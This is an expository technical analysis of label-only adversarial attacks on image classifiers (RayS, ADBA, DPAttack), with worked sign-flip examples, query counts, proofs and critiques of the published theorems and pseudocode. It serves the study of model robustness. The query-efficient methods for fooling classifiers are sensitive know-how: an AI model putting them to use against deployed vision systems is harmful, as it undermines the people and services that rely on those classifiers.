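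An attacker who sees only labels has no loss to maximise at a fixed ε, so Chen and Gu let the length of the change vary and minimise ρ(s) over all 2ⁿ sign vectors. This has two practical advantages over the continuous searches. Along a sign vector, ρ is the largest change to any input value, so the search minimises the quantity that has to fall below ε, whereas OPT and Sign-OPT in their usual form minimise an L2 distance. There is also no probe size β to choose, because the smallest possible step is to flip one sign. Chen and Gu describe the attack as free of hyperparameters apart from the query limit. This is a slight overstatement, since their code also fixes a search tolerance, a starting vector and an order of flips, but there is no step size to tune for each model.

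The restriction also has a drawback, because the smallest change that fools a real network may lie on a face of the cube or inside it, where a search over corners will miss it. There are also still 2ⁿ candidates, a number with 925 digits for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack can test only a tiny share of them and needs a rule for choosing which.

### Flipping one sign at a time

The naive version of RayS is a greedy search:

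1. Start with the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and set the best radius to infinity.
2. Copy the best vector and flip the sign of one entry. Begin with the first entry and move on by one each time, returning to the first after the last.
3. Make the fast check: query the image at the current best radius along the new direction. If the label is still the original one, discard the direction and go back to step 2.
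4. If the label has changed, measure the new radius by binary search between 0 and the current best radius.
5. If the new radius is smaller, keep the new vector and its radius. Go back to step 2.

A direction that fails the fast check takes one query instead of a whole binary search. While the best radius is still infinite, the binary search starts from ρ = 1, which shifts every image value by the full range from 0 to 1. The attack clips values outside that range, so the image at this radius contains only zeros and ones.

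As in the first section, the binary search makes the midpoint the lower end of the interval if it still has the original label, and the upper end otherwise. The pseudocode in Chen and Gu's paper swaps these two cases. Implemented as written, it would return either the old radius or one close to zero, depending on which half of the interval contains the boundary. Their released code has the correct rule.

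Like the continuous searches, RayS scales every direction to L2 length 1, so its radius is √n times ρ(s). The scaling doesn't change which of two sign vectors has the shorter radius, but it affects the precision of the binary search. The code stops each search when the interval is shorter than 0.001 in L2 length. On a 224 × 224 image, that is less than 0.000003 per input value, around 1,500 times finer than one 8-bit brightness step. Starting from ρ = 1, the search takes 19 queries on such an image and 16 on a CIFAR-10 image. Liu and colleagues put the usual number of queries at about 20. This precision has some use, because flipping a few of the 150,528 entries changes the radius very little.

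Chen and Gu justify the fast check by arguing that if the label at the current best radius is still the original, the new direction can only be worse. They implicitly assume that the label never changes back once the ray has crossed the boundary. If the ray passes through a thin region of another class and returns to the original class before the best radius, the fast check discards a direction better than the current one.

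Even with the fast check, the naive version is too slow for large images. Suppose the loss is linear, the attack has measured a finite starting radius, and half of the starting signs are wrong. One pass over all n entries requires a fast check for each entry and a binary search for each wrong sign. At 15 queries per search, the total is about 26,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.3 million for a 224 × 224 image.

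### An example with four input values

Take the linear loss again, with gradient a = (3, −2, 1, −1), and suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by 0.35. The boundary radius is then

ρ(s) = 0.35 / (3s₁ − 2s₂ + s₃ − s₄),

or infinity if the sum in the denominator is not positive. Chen and Gu never measure the starting direction itself, but Liu and colleagues do so in their account of the naive version, and the example follows them. (The search accepts the same flips in the table either way.)

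| Entry flipped | Sign vector tested | Sum | Radius ρ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.35 | start |
| 1 | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | −5 | infinite | rejected |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 5 | 0.07 | accepted |
| 3 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 3 | 0.117 | rejected |
| 4 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 7 | 0.05 | accepted |

For the second flip, the fast check queries the image at radius 0.35. The loss has risen by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, more than the 0.35 needed to change the label, so the binary search runs and finds a radius of 0.07. For the third flip, the fast check queries the image at radius 0.07. The loss has risen by only 3 × 0.07 = 0.21, so the label is unchanged and the attack drops the direction after one query, without measuring its radius of 0.117. In RayS's own units, all these radii are twice as large, because √4 = 2.

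The final vector, (1, −1, 1, −1), is the gradient sign. But if the perturbation bound is ε = 0.08, the attack already succeeds after the second flip, when the fourth sign is still wrong. An attack that stops as soon as it is within ε can therefore have a perfect success rate without recovering the gradient sign.

The example also shows what one fast check measures under a linear loss. Let A be the current sum and let S be the set of entries to flip. Flipping them changes the sum to

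A − 2 · (sum of aᵢsᵢ over i in S).

If the current radius is finite, the flip shortens it exactly when the total contribution of the entries in S is negative before the flip. So each fast check returns the sign of one partial sum of the gradient. In the naive version, S has one member, so the check shows whether that member's sign is right.

### Flipping blocks

The hierarchical version uses the same fast check and binary search but flips many signs at once. At stage j, it cuts the sign vector into 2ʲ equal blocks and tries flipping each block in turn, then moves on to stage j + 1, where the blocks are half as large. Once 2ʲ exceeds n, each block is a single entry and the attack becomes the naive version. Chen and Gu used the hierarchical version in all their experiments.

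They justify the blocks by earlier findings that the gradient entries of neighbouring pixels are correlated. If all the gradient entries in a patch have the same sign, one flip can correct the whole patch. Suppose the numbers in the four-value example came in the order (3, 1, −2, −1). The starting sum is still 1 and the radius 0.35. Flipping all four entries at stage 0 fails, and so does flipping the first pair at stage 1. The third flip, of the second pair, reaches the gradient sign, which raises the sum to 7 and shortens the radius to 0.05.

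In the released code, stage 0 flips the all-ones vector to all minus ones, and the fast check uses an infinite radius. After clipping, the first query on any image is therefore a black image. If the model gives it a different label from the original, which is likely for most photographs, the binary search measures how far the attacker must darken the whole picture before its label changes. The attacker then tries to improve on this uniform darkening in the rest of the search.

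The blocks are runs of consecutive entries in the flattened image, which the code stores one colour channel after another and row by row within each channel. With two blocks on a CIFAR-10 image, the first contains the red channel and the top half of the green one. At stage 5, nearly all of the 32 blocks are three full rows of a single channel. These are strips, not the square tiles that the correlation argument suggests. Horizontal neighbours almost always share a block, but vertical neighbours are a whole row apart in the vector and are separated much sooner. A pixel's red, green and blue values are in different blocks from an early stage.

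### Gain cancellation

In the original order, a = (3, −2, 1, −1), the blocks are much less useful. Stage 0 flips the whole vector and gets a sum of −1. At stage 1, flipping the first pair also gives −1, so neither direction ever reaches the boundary. Flipping the second pair gives

3 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 1,

the same sum as before, and the radius stays at 0.35. The second pair contains one right sign and one wrong sign, with gradient entries of equal size. Flipping both corrects one and spoils the other, so the two effects cancel.

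The direction produced by this failed flip reaches the boundary at exactly the current best radius, so it passes the fast check and the attack uses ten more queries on a binary search that yields no improvement. The radius first falls at stage 2, when the search flips single entries. In this example, the hierarchical search tries seven directions in total to reach the gradient sign, and the naive search tries four.

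Liu and colleagues call this effect gain cancellation and give it a short formal statement. Let u be the gradient sign. For a block S, write C(S) for the sum of uᵢsᵢ over its entries, which is the number of right signs minus the number of wrong ones. If the block is divided into parts P₁, P₂ and so on, then

|C(S)| ≤ |C(P₁)| + |C(P₂)| + …

by the triangle inequality, and the left side is strictly smaller whenever some parts have a positive C and others a negative one. A large |C(S)| is useful to the search either way. If it is negative, flipping the block corrects many signs at once, and if it is positive, a failed flip confirms that most of them are right. A block whose parts disagree has a small |C(S)| and offers little of either.

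C(S) counts every sign equally, but the radius also depends on the size of the gradient entries. The first pair in the example has C = 0, yet flipping it turns a finite radius into an infinite one, because the entry of 3 outweighs the entry of −2. A flip can even shrink the radius while reducing the number of right signs. Suppose a block has gradient entries (−3, 1, 1) and all its current signs are +1. Flipping it raises the sum by 2, so the attack accepts the flip, but the number of right signs in the block falls from two to one. Later stages, if the attack reaches them, can correct the signs that the flip made wrong.

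How much the gradient entries in a block cancel depends on how their signs are arranged. In the worst case for blocks, all gradient entries have the same size and their signs vary independently. Even the best choice of one sign per block of b entries then reaches only about √(2/(πb)) of the sum that FGSM reaches. For blocks of 48 values on a CIFAR-10 image, this share is 0.12, and the radius is almost nine times that of the gradient sign. If the gradient entries within each block all had the same sign, the share would be 1.

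Real gradients lie between these extremes. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring gradient entries remain correlated even when only their signs are kept, which supports Chen and Gu's use of blocks. But Liu and colleagues also found that, among the largest 2% of gradient entries on ImageNet networks, runs of equal sign were about one value long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. The entries with the most influence on the loss therefore change sign at the scale of single pixels, so large blocks cannot match their signs.

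### The local-optimum theorem

The theoretical result in the RayS paper is about the naive version. Chen and Gu define a sign vector s as a local optimum if ρ(s) ≤ ρ(s′) for every sign vector s′ that differs from s in at most one entry.

**Theorem.** Given enough queries, the naive search returns a local optimum.

Chen and Gu prove by contradiction that no single flip in the returned vector gives a smaller radius. If one did, the search would have found it while going through the entries and would not have returned that vector. The proof assumes that the search eventually settles on one vector, which needs a short argument of its own.

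**Proof.** Each vector that the search accepts has a strictly smaller radius than the one it accepted before, so it never accepts the same vector twice. (It may return once to the starting vector, whose radius it did not measure at first.) There are only 2ⁿ sign vectors, so it accepts at most 2ⁿ flips and then accepts no more. After the last accepted flip, the next n attempts flip each entry of the same vector once, and the search rejects all of them. Each of these n neighbours therefore has a radius at least as large as that of the current vector, which is the definition of a local optimum. If the search never accepts a flip, all neighbours of the starting vector have an infinite radius, so the starting vector is itself a local optimum. ∎

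The proof assumes that the attack measures radii exactly and that the fast check never rejects a better direction. With a finite tolerance, the result holds only up to small differences in radius. The proof also requires the search to visit every entry, but the paper's pseudocode skips the last one because it resets the counter on reaching n, before flipping the n-th entry. In the four-value example, the search would therefore stay at (1, −1, 1, 1) with a radius of 0.07, although flipping the fourth entry gives 0.05. The released code visits every block, and *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) restates the hierarchical search with the counter corrected.

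### Local optima that are not the best direction

For a linear loss, a local optimum with a finite radius is also the global optimum. If any sign with a nonzero gradient entry were wrong, flipping it would increase the sum and shorten the radius, so at a local optimum all such signs are right. Once the attack has measured a finite radius, one pass over the signs reaches the optimum, because whether a flip helps does not depend on the other signs.

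This argument fails when the radius is infinite, even for a linear loss. Suppose a = (−1, −1, −1, −1), with the label again changing at a rise of 0.35. The all-ones vector has a sum of −4, and each of its four neighbours has a sum of −2. None of these rays reaches the boundary, so their radii are all infinite and the naive search stays where it is. The all-ones vector counts as a local optimum under the definition because its radius is no larger than its neighbours', yet the opposite vector has a radius of 0.0875. The hierarchical version finds that vector on its first move, which flips every sign.

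This problem is rare in untargeted attacks on photographs, since a black image usually has a different label from the original, but it is common in targeted attacks. The released code accepts a target class, and Yuan and colleagues tested whether RayS's candidate directions reach it. In 100 trials with 200 directions each, at least one direction reached the target class in 72% of trials on CIFAR-10, 38% on CIFAR-100, and 6% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The candidates on CIFAR-10 had an average pairwise cosine of 0.85. Until the search finds a finite radius, every direction it tries is the starting vector with one block flipped, so it keeps testing the same small part of the space.

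A search can also get stuck at a finite radius when the clean image lies between two other classes. Suppose an input has two values, and its label changes if their total rises by 0.4 or falls by 0.2. Along (1, 1) the radius is 0.2, along (−1, −1) it is 0.1, and along the two mixed directions the total stays constant, so the label never changes. The vector (1, 1) is a local optimum with twice the smallest possible radius. If ε is 0.15, a naive search that starts there fails, even though the corner in direction (−1, −1) would change the label. Flipping the whole vector would again solve this case, but with thousands of input values there are far more combinations of signs than blocks to flip.

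The theorem does not bound how much larger a local minimum can be than the global one. The *Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* explains that Moon and colleagues relate their problem to submodular functions, for which adding an element to a set helps less as the set grows. Chen and Gu assume no comparable structure for ρ.

The theorem also leaves the number of queries open. "Enough" could mean up to the 2ⁿ accepted flips in the proof, each with its own binary search. Under a linear loss, one pass from a measured finite radius is enough, but the theorem does not determine where a real network falls between these extremes.

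### The hierarchical version under a query budget

The theorem carries over to the hierarchical version only if the attack reaches single entries and then continues until a full pass brings no improvement. Through stage j, the attack has tried up to 2ʲ⁺¹ − 1 directions, each of which takes at least one query. On a CIFAR-10 image, the single-entry stage begins after roughly 4,000 directions, so whether 10,000 queries allow a full pass depends on how many binary searches the attack makes. On a 224 × 224 image, that stage begins only after well over 100,000 directions. With 10,000 queries, the search gets no further than stage 13, where a block still has about 18 values.

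Most successful attacks end much earlier. In Chen and Gu's test on ResNet-50, the median was 296 queries, and stage 9 cannot begin until the attack has tried 511 directions. At least half of the successful attacks therefore never used a block smaller than 588 values, or about two and a half rows of one colour channel, and the sign vectors they found are constant on each of 256 strips.

Such a vector need not be a local optimum even among vectors made of these strips. The attack tries each block only once per stage, and on a real network a flip that it rejected early may become worthwhile after it has accepted others. With a linear loss, this cannot happen if the attack has already measured a finite radius when the stage begins, because each block contributes to the sum independently. One pass then leaves every block with a contribution of zero or more, which is the best possible result for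 blocks of that size.

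## Cheaper comparisons, better starting directions and better blocks

RayS wastes queries in three ways. It runs a full binary search for every direction that passes the fast check, starts from a uniform darkening of the image, and flips blocks whose edges are unrelated to the pattern of the gradient. Two later attacks also search over sign vectors but waste fewer queries. ADBA avoids the full binary search. DPAttack compares directions the same way as ADBA but changes the starting vector and the blocks.

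### Comparing two directions at one radius

The idea behind the fast check can also be used to compare two new directions. If moving by r changes the label along the first but not along the second, those two queries are enough to establish that the first has the shorter radius. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) built an attack on this observation in *ADBA*.

ADBA starts from the all-ones vector with a stored radius of 1. In each round it takes two neighbouring blocks of the current vector and forms two candidates, one with the first block flipped and one with the second. It queries both at the stored radius, and there are four cases:

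- Neither candidate changes the label. Both are worse than the current vector, so the attack keeps the current vector.
- Only the first candidate changes the label. It becomes the current vector, and the stored radius stays the same.
- Only the second candidate changes the label. It becomes the current vector, again with the same stored radius.
- Both change the label. The radius is too large to tell them apart, so the attack halves it and queries both again. It keeps bisecting, downwards if both still change the label and upwards if neither does, until only one of them does. That candidate becomes the current vector, and the attack stores the radius of the last test.

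If the interval shrinks below 0.00001 before the candidates separate, the attack chooses the first one. The published pseudocode mistakenly computes the new bisection midpoint before it moves the end of the interval, so after both candidates fail, it keeps searching below the radius at which they failed. The paper's text describes the correct order.

In the four-value example from the previous section, a = (3, −2, 1, −1) and the label changes once the loss has risen by 0.35.

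| Entries flipped | True radii of the two candidates | Radius tested | Which candidate changes the label | Stored radius afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | infinite, 0.35 | 1 | second | 1 |
| 1, or 2 | infinite, 0.07 | 1 | second | 1 |
| 3, or 4 | 0.05, 0.117 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | both | not yet settled |
| 3, or 4 | 0.05, 0.117 | 0.0625 | first | 0.0625 |

The search reaches the gradient sign after 14 queries. Hierarchical RayS, with ten queries per binary search, needs 35 queries to get within a bound of 0.08, and one of its signs is still wrong at that point.

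ADBA can replace a good direction with a worse one, which RayS would reject, because the stored radius is only an upper bound on the true radius. Before the last comparison in the example, the current vector had a true radius of 0.07 but a stored radius of 1. Flipping entry 4 passed the test at radius 1 even though it would have lengthened the true radius to 0.117. Wang and colleagues considered also comparing the winner with the current vector, but in their preliminary experiments this took twice as many queries for very little improvement. When both flips would have helped, ADBA keeps only one, whereas RayS tests them in turn and can keep both.

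### Counting the queries in one comparison

Suppose each candidate's radius lies below the tested radius with probability p, independently of the other. The test then separates the two with probability 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so the best radius to test is the median of the distribution of radii. If every test is at the median of the remaining interval, the expected number of tests is

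1 · (1/2) + 2 · (1/4) + 3 · (1/8) + … = 2,

and at two queries per test a comparison takes four queries.

Plain ADBA bisects at the midpoint, which is the median only if all radii are equally likely. The variant ADBA-md uses a density that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured radii. This density rises towards the stored radius because flipping one block usually doesn't shorten the radius by much. With the published parameters, the median is about 0.73 of the stored radius, so ADBA-md makes its second test there instead of at 0.5.

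On six ImageNet networks, ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round and plain ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8. Wang and colleagues regard the first range as close to the predicted four, but the agreement is partly coincidental, because the prediction counts only the queries made after both candidates in a pair have passed the test at the stored radius. Testing both candidates takes two queries, so these pairs use six on average, and all other pairs use two. An average of 3.5 would mean that both candidates passed in about three-eighths of the rounds.

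The independence assumption is also doubtful late in a search. The two candidates differ in only two blocks, so their radii are nearly equal when the blocks are small. If the stored radius is 0.05 and the true radii are 0.0495 and 0.0499, plain ADBA has to test eight radii, using 16 queries, to separate them. A RayS binary search from the same radius takes about 15 queries on a 224 × 224 image. ADBA therefore saves the most queries while the blocks are large and the radii far apart, which is also when precise radii are least useful.

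Wang and colleagues count a RayS binary search as 10 queries and conclude that this is about 2.5 times as many as ADBA needs. The reduction over a whole attack is smaller, because RayS only runs a binary search after a successful fast check. In their test of 1,000 images on ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05, RayS averaged 1,244 queries, ADBA 794 and ADBA-md 686, and all three succeeded on about 99% of the images. ADBA-md needed about 17% more rounds than ADBA because it lowers the radius less each time, but it used fewer queries per round.

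### A starting pattern from the image's own frequencies

ADBA starts from the all-ones direction regardless of the image or model. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also describes gain cancellation, proposes a different start for its attack, DPAttack. If a network reacts strongly to noise at certain spatial frequencies, its gradient should have a lot of energy at those frequencies, and a starting pattern made of them should do better than all ones or white noise.

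The attacker builds the pattern as follows:

1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each channel into square blocks of, say, 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform to each block. This writes the block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from completely flat to finely striped. JPEG compression uses the same transform.
3. For each of the 64 patterns in each channel, compute how much its weight varies from block to block across the image.
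4. Draw random Gaussian noise for every weight, with the variance just measured for that pattern.
5. Transform the noise back into pixels and keep only the signs.

None of this requires queries, a substitute model or training. An image whose blocks differ mainly in broad light and dark areas gives a starting direction made of broad patches, while one with a lot of fine texture gives a finer pattern.

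The variances substitute for the model's sensitivity to each frequency, which the attacker can't measure. To test this substitute, Liu and colleagues added noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded the loss. On the vision transformer ViT-B-32, the correlation between this sensitivity and the image's own variances was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. On ResNet-50, the correlations for the colour channels were again above 0.9, but the correlation for brightness was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The poor match for brightness is serious because all the tested models were much more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

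An attacker who knew which frequency a model was most sensitive to could perturb only that one. Liu and colleagues tried this with the best frequency for ResNet-50. It raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by 8.5 points at 50 queries and 5 points at 500, but lowered it on ViT by as much as 21 points, so the image's own statistics are a safer choice when the model is unknown.

### How close the new start is to the boundary

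Liu and colleagues compared starting directions on ResNet-50 by the change per input value at which the label first changes.

| Starting direction | Average radius | Median radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RayS | 0.518 | 0.533 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 |
| Image of another class | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| ADBA | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 0.318 |
| Segments of alternating sign | 0.108 | 0.072 |
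| Random coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Noise with the image's frequencies | 0.078 | 0.069 |

RayS and ADBA both begin with the all-ones vector but have different starting radii, probably because they change the vector before taking their first measurement. RayS's code flips all of it, while ADBA flips one half or the other and keeps the better result.

The new start divides ADBA's radius by about 4.5 and RayS's by 6.6. Its median radius of 0.069 is not far above the usual bound of 0.05, so on many images little work remains. But the starts in the two rows above it achieve most of the same reduction without using the image's frequencies. Like the frequency noise, they have signs that change in patches rather than independently from one value to the next. This seems to matter more than which frequencies the patches contain, and it would explain why the new start works on ResNet-50 despite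 the missing correlation for brightness.

The pattern requires no queries, but DPAttack's complete starting procedure does. The best block size varies between models, so the attack draws one pattern for each of several block sizes and tests them all at a shared radius. If at least one succeeds, it discards those that fail, which extends ADBA's comparison from two candidates to several. This takes about 15 queries per image on standard models and 25 on models hardened against attacks. The attack then compares the winner with a smoothed version of the coloured squares, which takes about 13 more queries.

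### What Theorem 3 requires

Liu and colleagues also argue that the new start points, on average, towards the gradient sign. Let s be the starting vector and u the gradient sign. Their Theorem 3 imagines a Gaussian signal h that stands in for the true gradient and has its own variance at each frequency. Let kᵢ be the correlation between the starting noise and h at input value i, and let

γ = the average over all i of (2/π) · arcsin(kᵢ).

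Let η be the error from using h in place of the true gradient. If γ is positive and η is smaller than γ, then

E[s·u] / n ≥ γ − η > 0.

The same expectation is zero for a random start that is independent of the gradient and each of whose values is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

The arcsine comes from a standard fact about Gaussian variables. If two of them have mean zero and correlation k, they are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(k)/(2π), so the product of their signs averages (2/π) · arcsin(k). A correlation of 0.1 gives an average of 0.064, so the signs agree 53.2% of the time. The rest of the proof carries the correlation from frequencies to pixels and subtracts η.

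The theorem's result follows from its conditions, but the attack as described does not meet the requirement that the starting noise correlate positively with the gradient's stand-in. The attacker draws the noise from a distribution centred on zero without knowing the gradient, so every pattern is as likely as its opposite. Copying the variances gives the noise the right frequencies, but for any given image the expected value of s·u is still zero, as it is for white noise.

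The right frequencies can increase the absolute value of the alignment. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum of four independent random signs averages zero, and its absolute value averages 1.5. If the start instead gives all four values the same random sign, the sum still averages zero but is always 4 or −4. Such a start is equally likely to match every sign of the gradient or reverse every one, and an attacker can usually find out which with a query or two.

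This fits the measured radii better than the theorem does. Under a linear loss with a single boundary, half of all draws would point away from the boundary and have an infinite radius, yet the measured average was 0.078. A network with 1,000 classes has boundaries in many directions, and a pattern with the right frequencies is likely to reach one of them within a short distance. The infinite radii also undermine a corollary in which Liu and colleagues derive a shorter expected radius from Theorem 3, because an average that includes them is itself infinite.

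Liu and colleagues report that this start had the highest cosine with the gradient sign of those they compared. The draw alone cannot produce a positive average cosine. The average could be positive if the attack chose among several draws by their radius, since draws with a short radius are more likely to point the right way. It could also be positive if the gradient was computed at the point where the ray crosses the boundary, because the loss is usually rising along the ray there.

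### Blocks that follow the starting pattern

The fixed cuts in RayS and ADBA are harmless when the search starts from an all-ones direction. When it starts from a patterned direction, they split patches and group pieces of different patches into the same block.

DPAttack defines its blocks from the starting pattern. A run is an unbroken stretch of equal signs in the flattened starting vector, and the attack always flips whole runs. For the vector (+, +, +, −, −, +, +, +), the runs are entries 1–3, 4–5 and 6–8. Suppose the gradient's entries are all positive and equal, so only the middle run is wrong. Testing the runs from left to right corrects both wrong signs on the second try. If the search instead used fixed halves, then quarters, then single entries, each half would contain one wrong sign and three right ones, and two of the quarters would contain one of each. No flip would help until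 the search reached single entries, and it would correct the second wrong sign on its eleventh try.

A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, while starting directions with block sizes of 4, 8 and 16 have about 20,000, 11,000 and 6,000 runs. The attack merges the runs into two groups, then four, then eight, and compares neighbouring groups as ADBA does. When only one candidate in a pair changes the label, the attack also stores that candidate to compare with a later winner.

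The order in which the attack merges the runs matters. The algorithm first sorts the entries so that all the negative ones come before all the positive ones. Positive and negative runs alternate in the original vector, so their counts differ by at most one, and the first two groups are therefore all the negative runs and all the positive runs. Flipping the first group gives the all-ones vector, and flipping the second gives its opposite. At the next level the attack can do the same separately for different parts of the image, so in each region it can choose the starting pattern, the opposite pattern, all plus or all minus. Fixed halves offer only the starting pattern and its opposite when the start has a pattern, and only all plus and all minus when it does not.

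### Theorem 4 and its coherence assumptions

Theorem 4 compares the two ways of forming blocks by agreement, the share of signs in the current vector that match the gradient sign. It claims that after any number of queries t, the expected agreement is at least as high with runs as with fixed halves. It rests on two assumptions:

- Block coherence. The gradient sign consists of contiguous blocks, each with a single sign.
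- An informative start. In any run that lies entirely within one of these blocks, the expected share of right signs is 1/2 + δ, for some δ greater than zero.

Any sign vector satisfies the first assumption if the blocks can be one entry long, so the assumption is restrictive only when the blocks are long. Liu and colleagues support it with measurements of the gradient sign as a whole, but they also found that the largest gradient entries change sign almost from one value to the next. The second assumption is about the average over random starting directions. By the symmetry argument above, that average is exactly 1/2 for a fresh draw, so any δ must come from the queries used to choose among draws.

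The proof relies on gains cancelling within a block. Suppose a fixed block covers two neighbouring runs, and flipping them separately would change the agreement in opposite directions, with magnitudes g₁ and g₂. Flipping the whole block changes the agreement by only |g₁ − g₂|, while a search over runs can take the larger of g₁ and g₂, which is at least |g₁ − g₂|. Since both searches choose the best available block at every step, the one with better blocks keeps the higher agreement.

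This argument has several gaps. Both searches test blocks in a fixed order rather than choosing the best block first. Flipping neighbouring runs does not always have opposite effects on the agreement. The runs have opposite signs in the starting vector, but if the gradient changes sign at the same place, both runs are right or both are wrong, and flipping them together changes the agreement by g₁ + g₂. The proof also describes groups of runs that are neighbours in the vector, whereas the algorithm sorts the runs by sign first.

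The claim also cannot hold for every t, because a search that never splits a run cannot flip only the wrong signs within one. Suppose the start is (−, −, −, +) and the gradient sign is (+, +, −, +), again with entries of equal size. Flipping the first half corrects both wrong signs. The runs are entries 1–3 and entry 4, so a search over runs can do no better than (+, +, +, +), which has one wrong sign and a radius twice as long. Given enough queries, a search over fixed halves reaches single entries and can correct every sign under a linear loss, but a search over runs can do so only if the gradient sign is constant within each run. DPAttack has a fallback that splits runs or draws a new start. Liu and colleagues report that it was rarely needed on small images such as those in CIFAR-10 and never on ImageNet, where the query budget runs out long before the search could benefit from single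 entries.

### How much each change contributes

Liu and colleagues tested eight starting directions with both ways of forming blocks, with a limit of 500 queries. The targets were ViT-B-32 and a WideResNet-50 made more robust by including adversarial examples in its training. The table shows success rates in percent. The last row is for DPAttack's complete starting procedure, including the queries it uses to choose a pattern.

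| Start | ViT, fixed halves | ViT, runs | Robust WideResNet-50, fixed halves | Robust WideResNet-50, runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 52.5 | 70.5 | 16.5 | 42.0 |
| Uniform noise | 62.5 | 72.0 | 18.0 | 43.5 |
| Image of another class | 76.5 | 76.0 | 36.5 | 43.0 |
| All ones | 75.5 | 75.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Segments of alternating sign | 63.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 44.0 |
| Random coloured squares | 75.5 | 81.5 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
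| Noise with the image's frequencies | 75.5 | 85.5 | 28.5 | 47.0 |
| DPAttack's complete start | 77.0 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

With fixed halves, the better start barely helps on ViT and hurts on the robust network. On ViT, DPAttack's complete start raises the success rate from 75.5% with the all-ones start to 77.0%, a difference of three images out of 200, and the query-free pattern alone gives no gain. On the robust network, the complete start lowers the success rate from 45.0% to 37.0%, and the query-free pattern alone lowers it to 28.5%. A short starting radius is evidently a poor predictor of how the search will end. This is probably because flipping a large block reverses the fine pattern inside it but doesn't otherwise change it, so the search can't correct a wrong pattern until the blocks become small. The all-ones start has a long radius but no fine pattern to correct.

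When the search uses runs, the patterned starts overtake the all-ones start on ViT, and the complete attack reaches 85.5%. On the robust network it reaches 50.5%, which is 5.5 points (11 images) higher than with the all-ones start. The two schemes tie on both networks when the start is all ones, because that vector is a single run and the attack falls back on fixed halves.

The gains for Gaussian noise are harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' explanation that runs preserve coherent patches. Independently drawn signs have no coherent patches, and their runs average only two entries. Yet using runs raises the success rate from 52.5% to 70.5% on ViT and from 16.5% to 42.0% on the robust network, close to the all-ones results. The sorting step would explain this, because it lets the attack discard the noise and move to an all-plus or all-minus vector in its first comparison. Some of the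 advantage of runs may therefore come from letting the attack abandon a bad pattern. Testing runs without sorting would show how much.

The benefit also depends on the query budget and the image size. In the complete attack on ViT, replacing runs with fixed halves changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points at budgets up to 100 queries, lowered it by 11 points at 300, and by only half a point at 10,000, where nearly every attack succeeds. On a CIFAR-10 network, the same replacement changed the success rate by between −4.5 and +2.5 points across all budgets, with no clear trend.

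## Does ray search recover the gradient sign?

Liu and colleagues write that attacks like RayS can "asymptotically match white-box FGSM". This could mean that the search direction converges to the gradient sign, or only that the attack fools the model on as many images as FGSM does, whichever direction it ends on. Either result would matter little in practice if reaching it took more queries than an attacker can make.

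An attack can succeed before it has recovered every sign, as in the four-value example. To match FGSM on an image, it only needs a final radius of at most ε, and many of the 2ⁿ sign vectors may meet that condition.

### Exact recovery under a linear loss

When the loss is linear, one pass of flipping one sign at a time reaches the best sign vector, as noted for RayS. The full argument below is for a classifier with two classes, where a is again the gradient and the label changes once the loss has risen by c.

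**Theorem.** Suppose no gradient entry is zero and the search's current sign vector s has a measured, finite radius. After the search has tried flipping each entry on its own once, its vector equals the gradient sign.

**Proof.** Let A = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ. This sum is positive because the radius, c/A, is finite. Flipping a wrong sign sᵢ raises the sum by 2|aᵢ|, which shortens the radius, so the search accepts the flip. Flipping a right sign lowers the sum by 2|aᵢ|, which makes the radius longer or infinite, so the search rejects the flip. In both cases sᵢ is right afterwards, and the remaining flips do not touch it. After n flips, every sign is right. ∎

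The argument still holds when the image is clipped to values between 0 and 1. Clipping can reduce an entry's contribution to the loss, but a right sign still contributes more than a wrong one. The condition on the starting radius is mild under a linear loss, because if a ray points away from the boundary, the opposite ray points towards it.

If half the signs are wrong and each binary search takes ten queries instead of the 15 assumed earlier, the total for one pass is

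n + 10 · n/2 = 6n,

or about 18,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 900,000 for a 224 × 224 image. A budget of 10,000 queries covers about 1,670 entries. On the larger image, this raises the share of right signs from 50% to 50.6%.

A cleverer search could reduce the factor of six, but not below one if it has to work for every possible gradient. The attacker learns from each query only whether the label has changed. With k answers, an attacker can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases, and there are 2ⁿ sign vectors. Exact recovery therefore takes at least n queries in the worst case, far more than the usual query budgets allow for a 224 × 224 image. An attacker can use fewer only if the gradient has structure, or if a partly correct sign vector is good enough.

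### More than two classes

With a third class, the search can move away from the gradient sign even when every class score is linear. Suppose an input has two values, and the true class leads class B by 1 and class C by 1.3 in score. A change (δ₁, δ₂) reduces the lead over B by 2δ₁ − δ₂ and the lead over C by δ₁ + 1.6δ₂.

The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the sum of these two slopes, each weighted by the probability the model gives to that class. Here it is about (0.61, 0.04), so its sign is (1, 1). The label changes to C at a radius of 0.5 along that ray, and to B at a radius of 0.33 along (1, −1). A ray search that starts at the gradient sign flips the second sign and keeps the change because it shortens the radius, so the search succeeds at ε = 0.4, where FGSM fails.

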